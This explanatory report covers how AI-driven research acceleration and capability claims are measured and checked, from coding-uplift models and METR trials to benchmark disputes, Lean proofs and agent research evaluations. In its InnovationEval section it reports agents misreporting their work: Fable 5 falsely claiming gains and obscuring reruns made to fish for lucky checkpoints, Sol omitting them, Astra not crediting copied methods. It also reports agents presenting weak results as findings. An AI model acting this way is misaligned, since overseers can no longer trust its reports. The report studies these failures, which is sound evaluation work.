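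A more general model lets Kwa vary how easily code can replace other work. He expresses this as a number, *σ*. At zero, code can't replace other work at all, and the larger *σ* is, the more easily it can. Each value implies a different story about what has happened at Anthropic:

| *σ* | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
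| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will spend less time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and they have a lot of time left for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller increase in speed is enough to explain the same output.

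The two effects nearly cancel because of the particular size of Anthropic's increase. For values of *σ* near 1, Kwa shows that the logarithm of the uplift changes by approximately

> *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

The bracketed term is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = *e*² ≈ 7.4. Eight is close enough to this that the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any *σ* between 0.5 and 2. If the increase in code were very different, the uplift would depend much more on *σ*.

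Kwa's result is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. He set this share at half because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is substantially uncertain about it. If the share was a third, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be the cube root of eight, or two.

Eight times as much code is also probably worth less than it sounds. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and adjusting for this reduces Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. Kwa's central figure, which he calls "sketchy", is 1.83. Dividing by it reduces the growth in code to about 4.4 times and the uplift to between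 1.8 and 2.1.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa says that METR staff now produce programs they would never have written by hand, such as one that draws a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. He already assumes in his models that each additional piece of code is worth less, but he also assumes that people divide their time sensibly. If researchers write code because it has become more fun, the increase could look more important than it is. If half of the remaining 4.4-fold growth had no research value, the simple square-root calculation would give an uplift of only about 1.5.

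Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to eight times. One of his better arguments is that AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier AI code can't easily explain the later growth. His models also assume that AI helps only with coding. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and relying this much on a single number seems risky.

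AI progress speeds up less than researchers' work does, because research also requires computing power. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed of progress is the speed-up in researchers' work to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times faster. The similarity to the figure from the 16-week project is a coincidence. Doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5.

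In April 2026 Anthropic said that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. This statement, the eightfold increase in code, and staff reports of four times the output could all be roughly right, because they measure different things. The statement about overall progress is hard to check because Anthropic hasn't published the method behind it. METR later examined the question from inside the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

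### Self-reports and trials

METR's best-known test of whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their work ran from February to June 2025, with AI tools that are now well out of date. 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a profile on a mathematics education site, gives the main results. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source software projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and outside experts had predicted a reduction of 38–39%.

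After the trial, Kwa recounts, the developers still believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, when they had really worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. They had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated to the same degree, their reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.8-fold. This is only a rough illustration, since Anthropic's staff have much better tools and more practice with them. But even a large error in self-reports wouldn't turn a reported fourfold gain into a slowdown.

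In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported the results separately for the returning and new developers:

| | First trial, early 2025 | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
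| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | 19% more | 18% less | 4% less |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% more | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI helped. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than the figures suggest, because the developers who liked AI most were the least willing to take part, since joining meant doing about half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

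The lower pay probably made recruitment harder too. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its data was only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown, and began changing the study's design.

Developers would have the same difficulty if they tried to measure AI uplift among their own staff. The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do will be out of practice. Developers can avoid this by giving everyone AI and varying which model each person gets.

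In a pilot study in November 2026, METR randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

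Since METR chose the task, nobody could hold back the jobs that suited AI best. But the result compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either would help compared with using no AI. It also depends on the choice of eight hours as the endpoint. If progress with the older model had become very slow by the fifth hour, for example, a comparison with its five-hour result could give a quite different ratio. Making a script run faster is also unusually easy to score. A researcher who has to decide whether the script is worth running might gain much less from the newer model.

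The task resembles Anthropic's own test, in which the models' average speed-up rose from 3x to 52x in less than a year. That increase is far larger than METR's figure of 1.8, but Anthropic measured how fast the finished code runs, while METR measured how long people took to reach a given result. A developer could report either figure as a gain from better AI, although only METR's measures uplift.

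### Two proposals for common measures

Developers currently choose which of these figures to publish and how to define them. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, in four groups, that all developers could track.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; attempts to get sabotage past the company's checks; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
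| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; cases of AI subverting research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

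Several of these metrics concern whether people still understand and control the research, which can't be judged from speed alone. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, because a growing role for AI in important decisions combined with increasing defects in its work would be more worrying than either trend alone. They also want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, to find out whether AI is speeding up capabilities work more than safety work.

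Records of how researchers spend their time would help settle some questions in Kwa's analysis. Code is a poor replacement for their other work if Anthropic's staff now spend 17% of their time coding, and a good one if they spend 83%. Old calendars or surveys might also show whether coding took up half their time before AI. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would miss someone thinking about a problem on a walk, and many employees would understandably dislike it.

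Companies may not want to publish all this. Chan and colleagues consider the metric on high-stakes decisions particularly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. They also expect some companies to share good results and leave out weak ones. They therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but outsiders couldn't use the totals to check whether a particular company had met its milestone.

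*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to make it clearer which work AI has automated. It is named after a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but the database is too general for this purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could cover almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, such as watching training runs and catching problems as they emerge. It splits a task in two if AI seems likely to automate the parts at very different times.

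Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI gives meaningful help, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to produce them, perhaps from internal benchmarks. It also suggests asking researchers about their uplift on each task, which should give clearer answers than one question about their whole job.

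An average of the ratings would be misleading, because a laboratory could automate fifty minor tasks and still have to wait for people to choose its experiments. A better summary would combine Epoch AI's list with records of how researchers spend their time and trials of how much AI speeds up each task. Suppose coding used to take 50% of researchers' time and is now eight times faster, running experiments took 20% and is now twice as fast, and choosing and interpreting experiments took 30% and hasn't changed. Extending the bottleneck formula to these three activities shows that the work now takes 0.5/8 + 0.2/2 + 0.3 = 0.4625 of the original time, so research is about 2.2 times faster.

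Even this calculation would work only while AI does research in roughly the way people do. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they could communicate in other ways. A laboratory could then score badly on a task that its research no longer required.

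## How are benchmark scores and announced breakthroughs checked?

Outsiders can often check a single announced result, such as a benchmark score or a mathematical proof, even though they can't watch a laboratory's researchers at work. There are five common ways to do this.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | The model didn't learn the answers beforehand, provided nobody leaked them | Whether the questions are sound |
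| Rerun by a third party | Someone else gets the same score under stated conditions | Whether those are the right conditions |
| Official grading | The answers meet the standard that applies to other entrants | How the developer produced the answers |
| Literature search by specialists | A result is old, if they find it in print | Whether a result is new, if they don't |
| Machine-checked proof | A formally written statement is true | Whether it matches the announcement, and who did the work |

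### Two gold medals at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top school-age mathematicians six hard problems a year, each worth seven points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of the six, for 35 of 42 points. The companies used different graders.

OpenAI ran its own International Mathematical Olympiad exam for its model. Willison quotes Alexander Wei, an OpenAI research scientist, as saying that the model followed the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. According to Scientific American, three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs, and OpenAI posted them online. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the Olympiad's coordinators. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal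 standard*, and TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score of 35 points.

The choice of grader mattered because OpenAI's score of 35 was the lowest that earned a gold medal that year. If a stricter grader had taken one point off any of its five proofs, OpenAI would have had a silver. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody could be sure the medal was legitimate, since OpenAI had not taken part in the official testing. That seems too strong as a criticism of the mathematics, because anyone who suspected generous marking could read the proofs. It is a better criticism of the exam conditions, but official grading doesn't verify those either, because a coordinator who receives a finished proof can't tell how much computing power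 went into it or how many failed attempts the developer discarded.

The companies also argued about timing. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, another AI company with results to announce, said the Olympiad's board had asked participating companies to wait until 28 July. OpenAI announced its result more than a week before that date. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked him only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that the company had done so. The LessWrong post disputes this, and quotes a coordinator who said the Olympiad's jury found the announcement "rude and inappropriate". Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday 21 July. According to Willison, Demis Hassabis said the company had waited until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim, and that the organisers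 had then given it permission to publish.

None of this affects whether the proofs were right. But official checking takes time, and the company that went without it was the first to get press coverage.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website and marks them as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

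In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had listed them as open because he didn't know about those papers. Weil deleted the post.

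Only Sellke's wording was accurate, although Weil's differed by just a few words. GPT-5's search was useful because Erdős's problems are scattered across more than a thousand papers and a solution can easily go unnoticed. But finding an existing proof is a different ability from inventing one. Anyone at OpenAI could have caught the error before Weil posted, because GPT-5's output consisted of references to the earlier papers.

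A literature search can refute a claim of novelty but can't conclusively confirm one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had got an AI to solve Problem 333, which they believed no person had solved. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website found the solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. On 4 January the two friends had a proof of Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one, so the proof is new as far as anyone knows.

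In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using its Gemini model to work through 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. The team solved four and found old solutions to nine more, so more than two-thirds of its successes were rediscoveries.

OpenAI handled its next big Erdős result much more carefully. In May 2026, one of its internal models disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company published a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof's correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation", Quanta Magazine reports. It was also fairly easy to believe that the result was new, because mathematicians had generally expected the conjecture to be true and would probably have noticed an earlier paper that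 refuted it.

### Who held the answers to FrontierMath?

The usual worry about benchmark scores is that the model has already seen the answers. To reduce this risk, Epoch AI commissioned hundreds of original problems from mathematicians for its FrontierMath benchmark and keeps almost all of them private. The model submits a short program that returns its final answer, which lets a computer do the scoring but means that a lucky guess scores the same as an answer backed by a full proof.

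In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark, when earlier models had managed around 2%. People then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Their contract required Epoch AI to get permission before publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch AI received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

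Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization "should have pushed harder" for openness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this, a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said that Epoch AI couldn't endorse it before running its own test, according to All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay*.

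Epoch AI ran that test in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and the model scored about 10%. This score isn't directly comparable to the 25% OpenAI reported in December, because the released model was a different one, OpenAI may have given its version more computing power, and Epoch AI used a larger set of problems. The rerun showed that people who paid for o3 shouldn't expect the advertised performance, but not that OpenAI had made up its score.

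The held-back solutions allow a more direct test of whether OpenAI's access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 |

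If the model had memorised the solutions, it should have scored higher in the left-hand column in both rows. It scored higher in one row and lower in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. But 53 problems is a small sample. On Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance, so this comparison could detect wholesale memorisation but might miss a modest advantage.

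Keeping questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find, because few people can check them. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 deletions. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

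The argument over o3's 25% score is now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That score was on the corrected Tier 4, whose hardest problems can take a specialist several days.

### One model, 100% and 70%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests itself on games it hasn't published. It calls this set "semi-private" because the games pass through the developer's servers. The foundation requires developers not to keep the data, and it checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and hidden games.

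ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses them and says donors have no influence over its tests. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the costs it lists for GPT-6 Astra range from about $17,000 to $50,000, so it helps to check whether a tester follows its own rules.

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's standard setup made its models look worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. After every action the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it too. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move.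 OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason when comparing different companies' models. OpenAI's setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who can remember what they were thinking one move ago, and it is closer to what customers use. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between moves, though, so it can check the score but not everything that went into it.

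ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. The figures below are for models from October and November 2026. Claude's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't list the setup, but the score is far above Claude's standard result. All other figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Developer's own settings | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
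| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | About 80% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's model comes first in one column and Anthropic's in the other, so each company could truthfully claim to lead. The setup can also matter more than how long the model reasons. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

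Comparisons over time can also mislead when the scores come from different setups. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but these scores came from different setups, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, still an eightfold improvement. If a developer had promised "90% on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the setup, the milestone could have been judged either met or missed.

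### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. The author writes the statement and every step of the argument, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. This is especially useful for AI proofs, which can be long and which the people who post them may not understand. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked and no human has read.

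In September 2026 Epoch AI and Bloom launched a benchmark that accepts only Lean proofs. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, looking for difficult and interesting ones (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two, proving Problem 126 and disproving Problem 74 with a counterexample. Four other models solved none.

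These two proofs are very likely correct. Lean may contain bugs, but Epoch AI expects them to produce false positives very rarely (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Epoch AI also ran the proofs through a second program designed to resist attempts to cheat.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so somebody has to make sure that statement matches the intended problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean, an AI could immediately disprove the statement, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Disproofs need particular care because one small error in the formal statement can turn a true conjecture into a false one.

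Of the 68 formal statements in the Erdős benchmark, 50 came from a public collection run by Google, and an AI wrote the other 18 under Epoch AI's direction. Epoch AI's staff found no errors in those 18 when they first reviewed them, but they say they are not Lean experts and were looking for experts to check them again. Checking the statements is still much less work than checking the proofs, because a reviewer has to read only each statement and the definitions it uses.

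Getting the certainty of a Lean proof takes a lot of extra work. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep theorem, but the Lean version had to prove it from scratch because nobody had yet written it in Lean. A model could therefore solve one of Bloom's 68 problems and still score nothing because it reached its spending limit while translating the proof into Lean.

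Lean also can't show how much of the work an AI did. For Problem 728, Barreto and Price chose the problem and the model. GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that an answer was unknown, so they had learned to present problems to it as easier than they were. Barreto then used a separate AI tool, Aristotle, to check the logic, and another user had ChatGPT write up the result. The mathematical ideas may have been entirely the AI's, but people organised the project. The division of labour is clearer in the Erdős benchmark, because Epoch AI published its code and rules. People chose the problems and supplied the formal statements, and GPT-6 Astra did the rest alone.

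Failed attempts also matter. Epoch AI made further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five problems out of 68. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Someone who saw only the five proofs and their individual costs would greatly overestimate how easily the model solves such problems. When proofs come from inside an AI company, outsiders usually have no data on the failed attempts because, as Epoch AI notes, the companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

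## How do outsiders test whether AI can do research?

In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sol's 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. Outsiders can get fuller evidence by setting a research task themselves and reporting every result.

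Most outside tests give an AI agent a score to improve, much like Anthropic's own test of training code. But researchers also have to choose between hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach has failed.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October 2026. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong older method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars. The agents had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. They had no internet access, and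 neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training.

Sol did better than Fable 5. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the older method, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of real time and counted only the parts of Sol's work that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

A hypothetical example shows why training time matters. Suppose the older method scores 50 after ten hours of training and SDPO scores 60. Sol's method scores 53.5 after twenty hours, which is 35% of the ten-point gain. After ten hours it scores only 51.5, or 15% of the gain. A researcher with a fixed number of chips would care about the ten-hour result, because the extra ten hours could have gone into another experiment. Even the 15% may not reflect much invention, since Sol seems to have achieved it by copying methods it had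 access to.

Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, though Fable 5 claimed that it did. Both Fable 5 and Sol had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above a typical run, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

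The agents also explained their mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms did very little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but couldn't tell whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. Whatever the cause, a person had to check everything, which takes up some of the time an automated researcher should save.

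By the time Epoch AI finished the study, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't credit even though it had searched the code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

These runs tested whether a model could recall a published method and make it work, so Astra's higher score isn't evidence that it is more inventive than Sol. Astra's failure to match the paper's results is more informative. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and it still fell short of those results, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

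InnovationEval's main weakness is that it has so far used only one human discovery, and a successful one. Other research teams may well have spent 3,000 GPU-hours on ideas that didn't work and never published them. The agents fell far short of a good paper, but the experiment doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher. To find that out, Epoch AI would have to give several human teams the same starting code and budget.

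### Letting the original authors grade the work

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on papers that weren't public yet, so no model could have memorised the answers. In these "shadow evaluations", an agent tackles a paper's main question, and its authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data.

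Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of credits to pay for its own use, further credits for GPUs, and full access to the web. It ran inside OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task). The authors gave these grades:

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
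| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both were clear rejections, although the agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions similar to the authors'. They tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got weak negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

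The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also exceeded the limits on paper length, and finished with hours left and more than half of their credits unspent.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their early conclusions. The difference matters for forecasting because a developer might be able to fix the second problem fairly soon with a tool that makes the agent start again, while it is less obvious how to make an agent creative.

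The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some were also co-authors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team had helped write the paper on tables. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that progress on easily scored tasks will lead to recursive self-improvement in any broad sense. These are real conflicts, but they probably don't explain grades this low, especially as the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the drafts.

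Anonymous peer review would avoid some of the bias, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two committees and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. A more practical check is to publish the agent's paper and detailed logs, as Kirgis and colleagues did for the personas paper. They withheld both for the other question because the human paper was still unpublished.

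A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's article objected that the experiment tested the OpenClaw scaffold as well as the model. Kirgis and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by repeating one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol made nearly all the same mistakes, so a bad scaffold is unlikely to fully explain them.

### Turning task length into a score

METR's time horizon covers many more tasks, but they are less like open-ended research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts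 the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.

METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In a simple version, if people need time *t* and the agent's 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of success is

> 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

For an agent with a horizon of two hours, the formula gives these chances:

| Time people need | Chance of success |
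|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same agent's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. In practice, METR fits the curve to the agent's successes and failures, so it may be steeper or shallower than this one. If a newer agent succeeded on half of the four-hour tasks and a third of the eight-hour ones, its 50% horizon would be four hours.

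A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

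The human times come from people who were new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on METR's choices. METR's average human times leave out failed attempts. Accounting for these raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too, so the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that more skilled people attempted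 the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

Equal growth in the time horizon doesn't always mean equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer promises to multiply its time horizon by ten, the difficulty of doing so depends heavily on where it starts.

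### Too few long tasks, too much cheating

A time horizon is hard to measure when a model can do nearly everything in the test. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less. In the simple formula above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at 83% of eight-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon at 91%. In a test with 20 such tasks, that doubling would add one or two successes.

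In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that METR more often has to guess how long humans take when the tasks are long. METR's website eventually warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

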